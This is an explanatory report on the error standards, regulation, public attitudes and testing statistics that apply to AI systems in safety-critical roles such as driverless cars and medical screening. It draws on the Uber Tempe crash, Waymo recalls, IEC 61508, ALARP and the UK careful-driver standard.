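# Deploying AI in Safety-Critical Roles: Error Standards, Cost, Error Detection and Reasons for Non-Use

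## What makes an AI role safety-critical

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has a safety-critical role when its failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. AI already drives taxis in American cities and looks for disease in medical scans, and engineers are testing machine learning in surgical robots and power grids. Whether a role is safety-critical depends on the task rather than the program, so a program that recognises dogs in photographs is harmless in a phone album but safety-critical when its output controls a car's brakes.

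"Safety-critical" is a narrower term than "AI safety" as used in public debate. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the US National Academies, covers only physical harm. The committee left out privacy, fairness and economic inequality, though it acknowledged that they deserve urgent attention.

### Harm, risk and safety

The committee adapted its basic vocabulary from Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft technical standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. Guide 51 divides how often harm occurs into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For a driverless car and a pedestrian, these are how often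 people step into the car's path, how often the car then fails to brake, and whether the person can still jump clear. An engineer can lower the risk by improving any of these three factors or by reducing the force of the impact.

Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk is the level of risk that a society accepts in a given context. Safety therefore doesn't require zero risk. ISO/IEC advise standards writers to avoid the word "safe" where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers take "safe" as a guarantee that nothing can go wrong.

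Safety is a matter of degree. The definition sets a yes-or-no test, whether a system's risk is below the tolerable level, but risk varies continuously and people change the level they tolerate. The Wright brothers accepted far more risk than airline passengers do now. For commercial jets in 2022, the National Academies cite a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights, at which someone flying every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft is different in military use. ISO/IEC include cost effectiveness among the factors that set the tolerable level and call for the level to be reviewed when new technology makes improvement affordable, so a system that passes today could fail in ten years without having changed. The level required in practice also varies by field.

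### The component and the system around it

An AI model affects the world through sensors, other software, brakes, staff and procedures. The learned model is a component, while the system is everything that turns the model's output into an event, including people. Risk is a property of the system. In the typical self-driving architecture that the National Academies describe, the perception stage alone has eight vision components. Their outputs go to modules that merge them and locate the car, then to planning and control. A camera model may miss a lorry without consequence because the radar detects it. A car may also crash even though no part of it has broken down.

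Something similar happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Academies describe the crash as a perception failure, and the software did misclassify her, labelling her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) considered a wider range of causes. According to their report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

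The NTSB's full report explains how those seconds were lost. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. The design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do out of concern about false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. The human operator, who was the backup, spent most of the last six seconds looking down. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. A better classifier might have saved the woman, but so might several changes unrelated to machine learning.

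AI systems also differ in whether they advise a person or act on their own outputs. Forward collision warning, which the National Academies list among the current uses of machine learning in cars, alerts the driver to an impending crash, and the driver decides whether to brake. Waymo's driverless taxis act on their outputs directly. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that they make over half a million trips a week and that Waymo recalled 3,791 of them over a fault on flooded roads. According to the regulator's description in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, a car on faster roads could detect standing water and slow down but not stop. This is another case of a system failing where a component had worked. In San Antonio, floodwater swept an empty taxi into a creek.

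A single product can both advise and act. Volvo's collision system first alerts the driver, then brakes if the driver does nothing. When a system acts instead of advising, a person loses the chance to reject a mistake before it takes effect. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes the same shift in language models that gain access to tools, where a small misreading that would once have produced incorrect text can now alter data or permissions.

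Limiting an AI to giving advice is less of a safeguard than it seems if people follow the advice without checking it. A system that acts directly may still depend on people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at intersections with dead traffic lights. According to the company, as reported in SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026), the cars all requested confirmation from remote staff at once, and the staff could not keep up.

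### Why a learned component differs from ordinary software

Engineers specify ordinary software in writing. They might require that train doors stay locked while the train is moving, and a tester can check the program against that requirement. According to the National Academies, the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples. People draw boxes around pedestrians in a large number of images instead of writing down what a pedestrian looks like. An algorithm then adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters to reduce the model's errors on those images.

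A specification of this kind is always incomplete, because no one can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan that a car might meet. To fill the gaps, engineers assume smoothness, meaning that an input between two known examples should produce an output between the two known answers. Some learning algorithms do not reliably behave this way. Even if a model makes no errors on its training images, there is no guarantee that it will be right about the next image. The National Academies note that existing statistical bounds rest on assumptions that fail in practice.

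Written specifications also have gaps, and Uber's failure to provide for people crossing mid-block looks like one, but these gaps are easier to find than gaps in training data. A careful reader of a design document can notice that jaywalkers are missing. Nobody can find a missing case by looking through a million photographs or inspecting the trained network's parameters. It is also hard to tell which features of the examples a model has learned to use. Engineers discovered that one system for telling bears from dogs was treating snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Such a system scores well as long as the test pictures also show bears in snow and dogs without it.

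This is why the operational domain, the range of conditions for which the makers built and tested the system, matters so much. The National Academies also describe it as the domain that the training data covers, which can differ from that range. According to the NTSB, Uber's declared limits in Tempe were premapped routes, no highways, a top speed of 45 miles per hour, and no heavy rain or snow. The car was within all of these limits, on a route that Uber's test fleet had travelled about 50,000 times, when it encountered a woman walking across the road mid-block. The declared domain included that situation, but the design could not handle it.

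A model still produces outputs outside its domain, but without test results nobody knows how good they are. They may be fine, but the record is discouraging. The National Academies describe a racing drone, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions won easily. Models trained on one make of MRI scanner lose accuracy on another, and systems for diagnosing pneumonia do poorly on images from other hospitals.

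A natural remedy is to switch the system off when it leaves its domain. Checking location is easy, and Uber's software would engage only on a mapped route. But recognising fog or an unfamiliar type of object takes another learned component, which makes errors of its own. In an open setting such as a city street, the boundary of the domain often becomes clear only once the system is in service. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026 after some entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Neither situation is unusual, whichever component was at fault.

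### Misses, false alarms and prevalence

A learned component also makes two kinds of error inside its domain: it can miss a real hazard or condition, or raise a false alarm when there is none. Making a system more cautious usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, and making it less cautious does the reverse. SFist guesses that Waymo's flooding fault arose this way, as an over-correction of earlier software that stopped in traffic for small puddles. Uber's one-second braking delay is firmer evidence of the trade-off, because Uber gave its fear of false alarms as the reason for the delay.

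Suppose a hospital group uses an AI system to screen 100,000 people for a disease with a prevalence of 0.5%, so 500 of them have it. The system detects 90% of the people who have the disease and correctly clears 95% of those who don't.

| Invented example | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition present | 450 detections | 50 misses | 500 |
| Condition absent | 4,975 false alarms | 94,525 correct passes | 99,500 |
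| Total | 5,425 | 94,575 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,425 flags, 450 are right, which is about 8%, or one in twelve. People tend to expect something nearer 90%. The reason for the gap is that clear cases outnumber real ones by 199 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group swamps a high success rate on the small one. In general, if *p* is the prevalence, *s* the share of real cases caught and *f* the share of clear cases wrongly flagged, then

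share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With the figures above this is 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.04975), or 0.083.

This system gets 94,975 of the 100,000 cases right, which makes it about 95% accurate, but that figure is not very informative. A system that never flagged anyone would be 99.5% accurate and would miss all 500 patients. One that missed all 500 and also flagged 4,500 healthy people would be exactly 95% accurate. Accuracy counts misses and false alarms as equally bad, which they are not in most safety-critical roles. Estimating how much harm each does requires separate work.

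Accuracy also doesn't show how prevalence affects the share of flags that are right. Suppose the same system is used in a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, and it still catches 90% of real cases and passes 95% of clear ones. Its accuracy barely changes, at 94.5%, but now 9,000 of 13,500 flags are right, or two in three. A doctor who learned to trust the flags at the clinic would trust them far too much in general screening. Accuracy also depends on what counts as one output. A system that gets five in every hundred scans wrong and one that gets five in every hundred camera frames wrong are both "95% accurate", but the second makes errors far more often, because a car's cameras produce many frames in the time it takes to read one scan.

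The remaining questions are whether the system is good enough, whether anyone would notice its errors, and whether anyone should use it at all. Whether the screening system is good enough depends on the tolerable risk, the evidence for its 90% and 95% figures, and how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. Misses are harder to notice than false alarms, because each false alarm reaches someone who can overrule it, while the 50 missed patients get the same all-clear as 94,525 healthy people. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that plausible errors like these can be more dangerous than obvious ones because people come to trust a system that seems competent, though their perspective paper does not measure how common such errors are. On whether to use a system, the National Academies write that the decision to adopt a new technology is ultimately up to its users. That principle is hard to apply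 to the death in Tempe, because the person who died was not a user of Uber's technology.

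## How low an error rate must be

Aircraft engineers design to a fixed maximum failure rate. The operator of a British chemical plant has to keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further would be far out of proportion to the benefit. The maker of a driverless car has to show that the car drives at least as well as a good human driver. These rules define tolerable risk differently, so the same machine can meet one and fail another. The National Academies point out that a society loses safety if it tolerates too much risk and innovation if it tolerates too little.

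### A fixed rate of failure

The best-known target, 10⁻⁹ or one in a billion, comes from aviation. In their guidance on certifying large aeroplanes, the American and European regulators call a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft flying day and night would take 114,000 years to fly that long. The regulators intend that no aircraft of the type should ever suffer the failure. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours before retirement, the fleet logs 60 million hours, and at the maximum permitted rate each catastrophic condition has a 6% chance of occurring in that time.

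The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to a single failure condition. Regulators derived it from the record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ each. Crew error and weather also cause accidents, so the risk of flying is higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour. The record for commercial jets in 2022, 0.11 per million flights, is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour if a flight lasts two hours, or 55 times the figure for a single failure condition.

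IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has one range of acceptable failure rates for systems that have to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for systems that act more often or all the time, such as a speed controller.

| Level | Low demand: dangerous failures per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
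|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The National Academies suggest that traffic lights might need SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls SIL 4. A higher level also requires stricter design rules, more testing and usually more redundancy, so a low failure rate alone isn't enough to qualify.

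Suppose gas leaks at a plant about once in ten years, and the operator will tolerate an explosion no more than once in 5,000 years. An AI system watches for leaks and shuts the plant down, and an explosion follows whenever it misses one. Then

allowed failures per demand = tolerable explosions per year / leaks per year = 0.0002 / 0.1 = 0.002

The system is allowed to miss one leak in 500, which puts it in SIL 2. If leaks occurred every week, the operator would use the hourly scale, where one missed leak in 5,000 years is 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or SIL 3. The hourly scale suits equipment that stays broken until someone repairs it. A learned component can misread a particular leak even when nothing is broken, so its error rate per leak matters however often leaks occur. With 52 leaks a year, it could miss only about four in a million to stay within one miss in 5,000 years.

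### Comparing 97% with one in a billion

The National Academies conclude that existing machine learning methods alone cannot meet the 10⁻⁹ target. The best vision algorithm they cite classifies 97.0% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test collection of photographs, while safety engineers commonly expect 99.9999999%.

These two numbers have different units. The 97.0% is the share of photographs for which the right label was among the network's five best guesses, as reported in *EfficientNet*, a 2019 paper by Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le. The network's first guess was right for only 84.3%. The National Academies give no unit for the 10⁻⁹, which in aviation is a rate per flight hour. They describe the field as it stood at the end of 2024, so their comparison doesn't cover current systems.

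Comparing an error rate per image with the limits in IEC 61508 means little, because those limits apply to dangerous failures and a wrong label is not yet a dangerous failure. For example, a camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of 3% per image means 1,080 wrong labels an hour. On the standard's hourly scale, that is about 100 million times too many for SIL 1, the least strict level, but on its scale for rare demands, 3% falls inside SIL 1.

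Safety depends on how many wrong labels become hazards. Mistaking a van for a lorry rarely changes what a car should do. Errors also come in runs, because successive images show nearly the same scene. Suppose, for illustration, that each run lasts 30 images, that one mistake in 1,000 concerns something in the car's path and would lead the car to do the wrong thing, that other sensors catch all but one in 1,000 of these, and that the person in the way escapes injury nine times out of ten. The same classifier's 1,080 wrong labels an hour would then amount to 36 separate mistakes and 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ injuries, or one injury in about 280,000 hours.

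That is still 3,600 times worse than 10⁻⁹, and someone would have to prove every factor in the chain. The factors also depend on the design. Wrong labels were so dangerous in Tempe because Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her label changed. The National Academies similarly conclude from their own comparison that engineers have to build systems that reach the target even though the learned components can't. Their 97% figure is a good reason not to connect a classifier directly to the brakes, but it doesn't show whether a whole car is safe enough.

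No one holds human drivers to a standard of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour either. The American road safety regulator estimated 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, or 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at an average of 30 miles an hour. A driverless car that caused one death in a billion hours would be 360 times safer than that. A regulator who required this rate would exclude cars that fell short of it but could still prevent most road deaths.

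### As low as reasonably practicable

A fixed error rate gives engineers no reason to improve a system that already meets it, but British law does, because it requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, applies the same tests to this duty as to keeping risks "as low as is reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

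Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, inspectors sort risks at sites with major accident hazards into three regions. If a risk is intolerable, the operator must reduce it almost regardless of cost. If it is broadly acceptable, the operator can usually rely on established good practice, provided that practice is up to date and fits the site. Between the two, the operator has to argue the particular case, in more detail for higher risks. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the upper limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker, and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk. It sets the lower limit at 1 in a million per year for both.

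The HSE notes that the courts have given little guidance on what "reasonably practicable" means. Under the leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave out a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a measure whose burden slightly outweighs its benefit may still be compulsory. An operator that makes this comparison in money needs to put a monetary value on preventing a death.

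Suppose the gas detector leaves each worker with a 1 in 20,000 chance of death per year. That is twenty times below the upper limit, but the operator must still install a second sensor if it would halve the risk cheaply. If halving the risk meant rebuilding the plant, the present system might be good enough. The same error rate can therefore be lawful at one site and unlawful at another. The rule can also favour AI, because an operator will struggle to justify doing without a cheap detector that catches leaks staff miss. This flexibility is deliberate. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that the wording lets the regulator set goals for employers rather than prescribe what they do.

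In its document on the tolerability of nuclear risk, the HSE warned that exactly the same numerical limits do not apply to every industry, because hazards differ and people accept some more readily than others. Industry still uses the limits widely, and Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise the results in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. One easy mistake is to compare a single hazard with a limit meant for a person's total risk. A worker who faces 20 hazards, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, has a total risk of about 1 in 500, twice the upper limit. A supplier that tests only its own AI product against the limit for total risk makes this mistake.

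About 1,600 people a year die on Britain's roads, or roughly 1 in 40,000 of the population. The HSE doesn't set the standard for driving, but that risk would fall in the middle region of its scale. The HSE's upper limit would therefore not rule out a driverless car that killed people as often as human drivers do. To rule out such a car, road regulators need to compare it with human drivers.

### The careful driver as a benchmark

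Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels safely "if it travels to an acceptably safe standard", which the transport secretary must define. Section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the minister to frame the principles so that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The minister must also aim for roads that are safer than they would be without automated vehicles. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until the statement takes effect.

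The draft, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (June 2026), requires the cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, had considered two alternatives, which were that a car be safer overall than the average driver or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. The Department prefers the careful and competent driver to the average one because the average includes people who can drive well but are drunk, distracted or careless. It rejected a higher standard partly because nobody had defined one that it could measure, and partly because extra requirements would delay the cars and any reduction in deaths they bring.

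The Department also declined to set a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials are too small to show within the next few years whether a car meets one. Collision records vary in quality between police forces, risk differs between types of road, and crash figures arrive only after the minister has had to decide. The draft instead lists ten principles for driving behaviour, such as responding early to hazards and driving predictably. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* welcomes this choice on behalf of the technology industry, whose members would have to meet any target the government set.

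These are good reasons for not using a number yet, but the Department is assuming that cars which behave like careful drivers will, as a group, crash no more often than careful drivers. A driving examiner makes a similar inference about a learner, but can rely on the learner having human eyesight and common sense. A car could pass the same tests and still fail in a situation that no examiner thought to include. Dutch officials have a more exact idea of a careful driver, someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner, but this also describes skill rather than a crash rate.

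The consultation closed in September 2026, and the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the statement to go to Parliament in 2027.

The United Nations rules use almost the same benchmark. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* identifies two instruments, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but Regulation No. 185 will take longer. According to the United Nations' (2026) notice of 30 July, the regulation becomes binding unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. The earliest it can take effect is therefore late January 2027.

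Manufacturers of automated driving systems will have to show that their systems are at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they must do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, rather than through fixed tests. UNECE's proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the careful driver as a general concept. A manufacturer may compare its cars with crash data for a chosen group of drivers or with a list of good driving behaviours. The guidance does not presume that either approach is better, so two companies could meet the standard by measuring different things.

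These rules refer to "unreasonable risk" as well as to a careful driver. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft technical regulation called for proof that a system is free from such risk, and the European Commission requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document much the same. "Unreasonable" is as vague as "acceptably safe", but the comparison with a human driver makes it somewhat more specific.

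### The parity argument

All these rules rest on the following argument for letting machines take over once they are at least as safe as people.

1. People doing the task cause harm at a rate *h*.
2. In the same conditions, the AI causes harm at a lower rate.
3. The harms are alike in kind and fall on the same people.
4. Nothing else changes when the AI takes over.
5. Deploying the AI is therefore acceptable.

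The argument is powerful because, if its premises are true, keeping human drivers means choosing more deaths of the same kind among the same people. But each premise is harder to satisfy than it looks.

The human error rate, *h*, varies between drivers. Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have one crash per million miles, while drunk or distracted drivers cover the other 10% and have eleven, for an average of two. An AI with 1.5 crashes per million miles is better than the average but 50% worse than a careful driver. Whether it saves lives depends on whom it replaces. It prevents most of the crashes drunk people would have had if it drives them home, but it adds crashes if it replaces careful drivers. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) made a related objection in its evidence to the government, that comparisons with human drivers as a whole can mask differences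 in experience, impairment and conditions. Requiring AI to match careful drivers guards against adding crashes when it replaces them, but also keeps out some cars that would have prevented crashes by replacing drunk or distracted drivers.

The second premise depends heavily on the phrase "in the same conditions". A taxi service that stays off icy roads will look safer than drivers who have to use them. The British draft principles therefore require any comparison to use similar places and circumstances, and drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Conditions can also change after the comparison. The National Academies explain that learning algorithms tend to reach a low overall error rate by trading accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. Suppose an AI gets 0.1% of common cases wrong and 20% of rare ones, and 1% of cases are rare. Its overall error rate is 0.3%, which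 beats a person who gets 0.4% wrong in both groups. If rare cases rise to 3% of the total, the AI's rate rises to 0.7% while the person's stays at 0.4%. A hospital can cause such a shift just by taking patients from a different area.

The third premise concerns the kind of harm and who suffers it. Machines make some errors that people hardly ever make. The National Academies describe researchers fooling vision systems by putting stickers on real objects, and the best models scored not much above 70% on a standard test of resistance to such attacks. Unfamiliar errors are harder for others to avoid, because a pedestrian who has learned to expect drivers to be distracted by their phones has no such experience with sensor errors. A death caused by an unfamiliar error is no worse than one caused by a familiar error, and if the totals are right, they already include the extra danger. But a comparison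 based on past traffic may leave it out.

Total deaths can also fall while risk shifts from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 20 occupants and 60 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 80, but deaths among pedestrians, who gain least from the cars, would rise by half. The Department for Transport's sixth principle includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous Vehicles*, the lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne object that a duty to "be considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists sounds weaker than the careful-driver standard itself. The word "disproportionate" also allows some increase in risk, and the draft doesn't specify how much.

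Replacing people with a machine usually changes more than the error rate, contrary to the fourth premise. Human drivers mostly make separate mistakes, but thousands of driverless cars run the same software, so one fault can affect them all. If 10,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious crash on any given day, they have one crash a day on average, and a day with ten or more would come about once in 25,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 driverless cars would have the same average if a single fault made every car crash on one day in 10,000. Each passenger's risk is the same, but a city's hospitals could not cope with 10,000 crashes at once. The HSE already treats such events separately. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, it regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

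Although a fault in shared software can affect thousands of cars, as Waymo's flooding fault did, the company can correct it in all of them, which is impossible with a bad habit among human drivers. Whether a fleet is better than the same number of human drivers depends on how quickly the company finds a fault and how much damage the fault can do before then.

Deploying AI can also change how often people are exposed to a risk. If driverless taxis halve the rate of injury per mile, but cheap rides triple the miles that people travel by car, injuries rise by half. The screening system in the earlier example raised 4,975 false alarms among 100,000 people. If the low cost of AI led a hospital group to screen a million, the system would raise ten times as many at the same accuracy. More travel and more screening also bring benefits, so an increase in total harm doesn't by itself show that the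 AI shouldn't be used. But the people hit by the extra cars are often not the ones taking the extra rides. The second aim in the British Act, safer roads than there would otherwise be, accounts for the harm from added travel, which a per-mile comparison leaves out.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also assumes that the present level of harm, or a slightly lower one, is acceptable. Britain's government doesn't accept the present level. It wants to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 65% by 2035, from the level of 2022 to 2024. If traffic stays the same, a fleet that only matched the drivers of those years would have almost three times as many of these casualties in 2035 as the target allows. The assumption also conflicts with the ALARP rule, under which a company that could make its cars twice as safe at little cost couldn't justify only matching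 human drivers.

The parity argument survives these objections in a form much stricter than "safer than the average driver". Deployment is acceptable if the AI does better than a careful person in matching conditions, no exposed group is worse off, total harm falls, no single fault could cause a disaster, and the makers have made the cheap improvements.

### How much safer the public wants machines to be

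Many people ask for more than parity with humans. When the Law Commissions consulted on their three options, every respondent agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. In a later government consultation, 56% supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a stricter standard, and others doubted that the cars could meet this one. Respondents chose to take part in these consultations, so the percentages don't measure public opinion.

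The Department for Transport also commissioned six workshops with members of the public. Participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard. Many found the phrase ambiguous, but participants were more accepting once they understood that it meant better than average. The research group DG Cities found in a survey that safety was not a priority for many respondents, but that making the cars safer than careful drivers could still increase support significantly.

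*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu, 2019) reports a survey that asked 499 people whether they would accept scenarios with different levels of traffic risk. Some judged human-driven cars and others self-driving ones, so no one compared the two directly. The self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe to be equally accepted. Half of the respondents would find the risk broadly acceptable only if it were about a hundred times lower than the present risk on the roads.

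In a 2021 paper, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan examined why people demand such extreme safety from self-driving cars, in three studies with 4,566 participants. They attribute the demands to two biases: people distrust algorithms simply for being algorithms, and most believe they drive better than average. Someone who thinks they are safer than most drivers has no reason to switch to a car that is only safer than average, and this belief proved hard to change. On this view, regulators shouldn't base legal standards on the survey figures, because the figures reflect mistakes.

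The economic reply to strict standards is that delaying deployment can cause more deaths than it prevents. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled American road deaths if self-driving cars were allowed once they were 10% safer than the average driver, compared with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in most scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. The result depends on the cars continuing to improve once they are on the road, and it could reverse if early crashes turned the public against them.

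Bias explains only part of the demand for driverless cars to be safer than human drivers. A driver can slow down in the rain, while a passenger in a driverless taxi has to accept the software's judgement, and a pedestrian has not agreed to the risk at all. Regulators already take account of such differences. The HSE's upper limit on risk is ten times stricter for members of the public than for workers, so a demand for cars four or five times as safe as human drivers is not obviously irrational. A demand for cars a hundred times as safe is much harder to defend if people keep dying at the present rate until a car can meet it. People's answers may also change as more of them ride in driverless taxis.

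## Showing that the error rate is low enough

A limit on a system's error rate is useful only if someone can show that the system stays below it. The simplest way is to run the system and count its failures, which works well when errors are frequent. The screening system from the earlier example raises a false alarm for one healthy person in twenty, so a few thousand scans would measure that rate closely. Counting works badly for rare failures, because even a dangerous system will usually complete a short test without failing.

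### How long a clean test has to be

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, where a trial may be a mile, an hour or a demand, and that one trial doesn't affect the next. It gets through *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a clean run unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

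Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The top of this fraction is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the bottom is almost exactly −*p*, so

*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

This is the zero-failure bound. After 3/*p* trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*.

| Claim | Failure-free run needed |
|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 10 demands (the limit for SIL 1) | about 30 demands |
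| At most 1 missed gas leak in 500 (the earlier example) | 1,500 leaks |
| At most 1 failure in 10,000 demands (the limit for SIL 4) | 30,000 demands |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| At most 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

95% confidence means that if the true error rate were *p* or worse, a run this long without errors would happen at most one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below *p*, because that probability also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the test.

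A single aircraft system would take about 342,000 years to run for 3 billion hours, and 1,000 copies running at once would take 342 years. The gas detector is much easier to test. Its plant has only one leak in ten years, so 1,500 real leaks would take 15,000 years, but engineers can release gas on purpose and stage that many in weeks. The staged leaks have to resemble real ones, though, because a detector that passes 1,500 tests at the same valve on calm days may still miss a cracked pipe in high wind.

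Any failure during the test makes it longer. One failure raises the requirement from 3/*p* to 4.7/*p*, and three raise it to 7.8/*p*.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the bound to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

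Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes far longer. A fleet that is 20% safer will still kill people during the test, so the testers have to distinguish its death rate from a similar human one. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a test of about 5 billion miles has only an even chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. For a 5% improvement the figure is 215 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% improvement in the injury rate.

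They concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) infers that nobody may be able to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are already on the roads.

### Why other evidence doesn't close the gap

Software engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Ten thousand copies running at once would take 114 years, on average, to produce one failure.

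Engineers repair faults as they find them, and reliability growth models estimate the resulting improvement by extrapolating from the failures seen so far. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet their target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures, so each further improvement takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

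Developers may also hope to reach a low error rate by combining several mediocre components. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. Testers could check each component separately with a few thousand trials. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that components also fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose that 1% of pedestrians are hard to detect, that each sensor independently misses a tenth of these, and that neither misses anyone else. Each sensor still misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same one in 10,000, a hundred times more often than if their misses were unrelated. Engineers have to test the two sensors together to discover this, which again takes a very long time.

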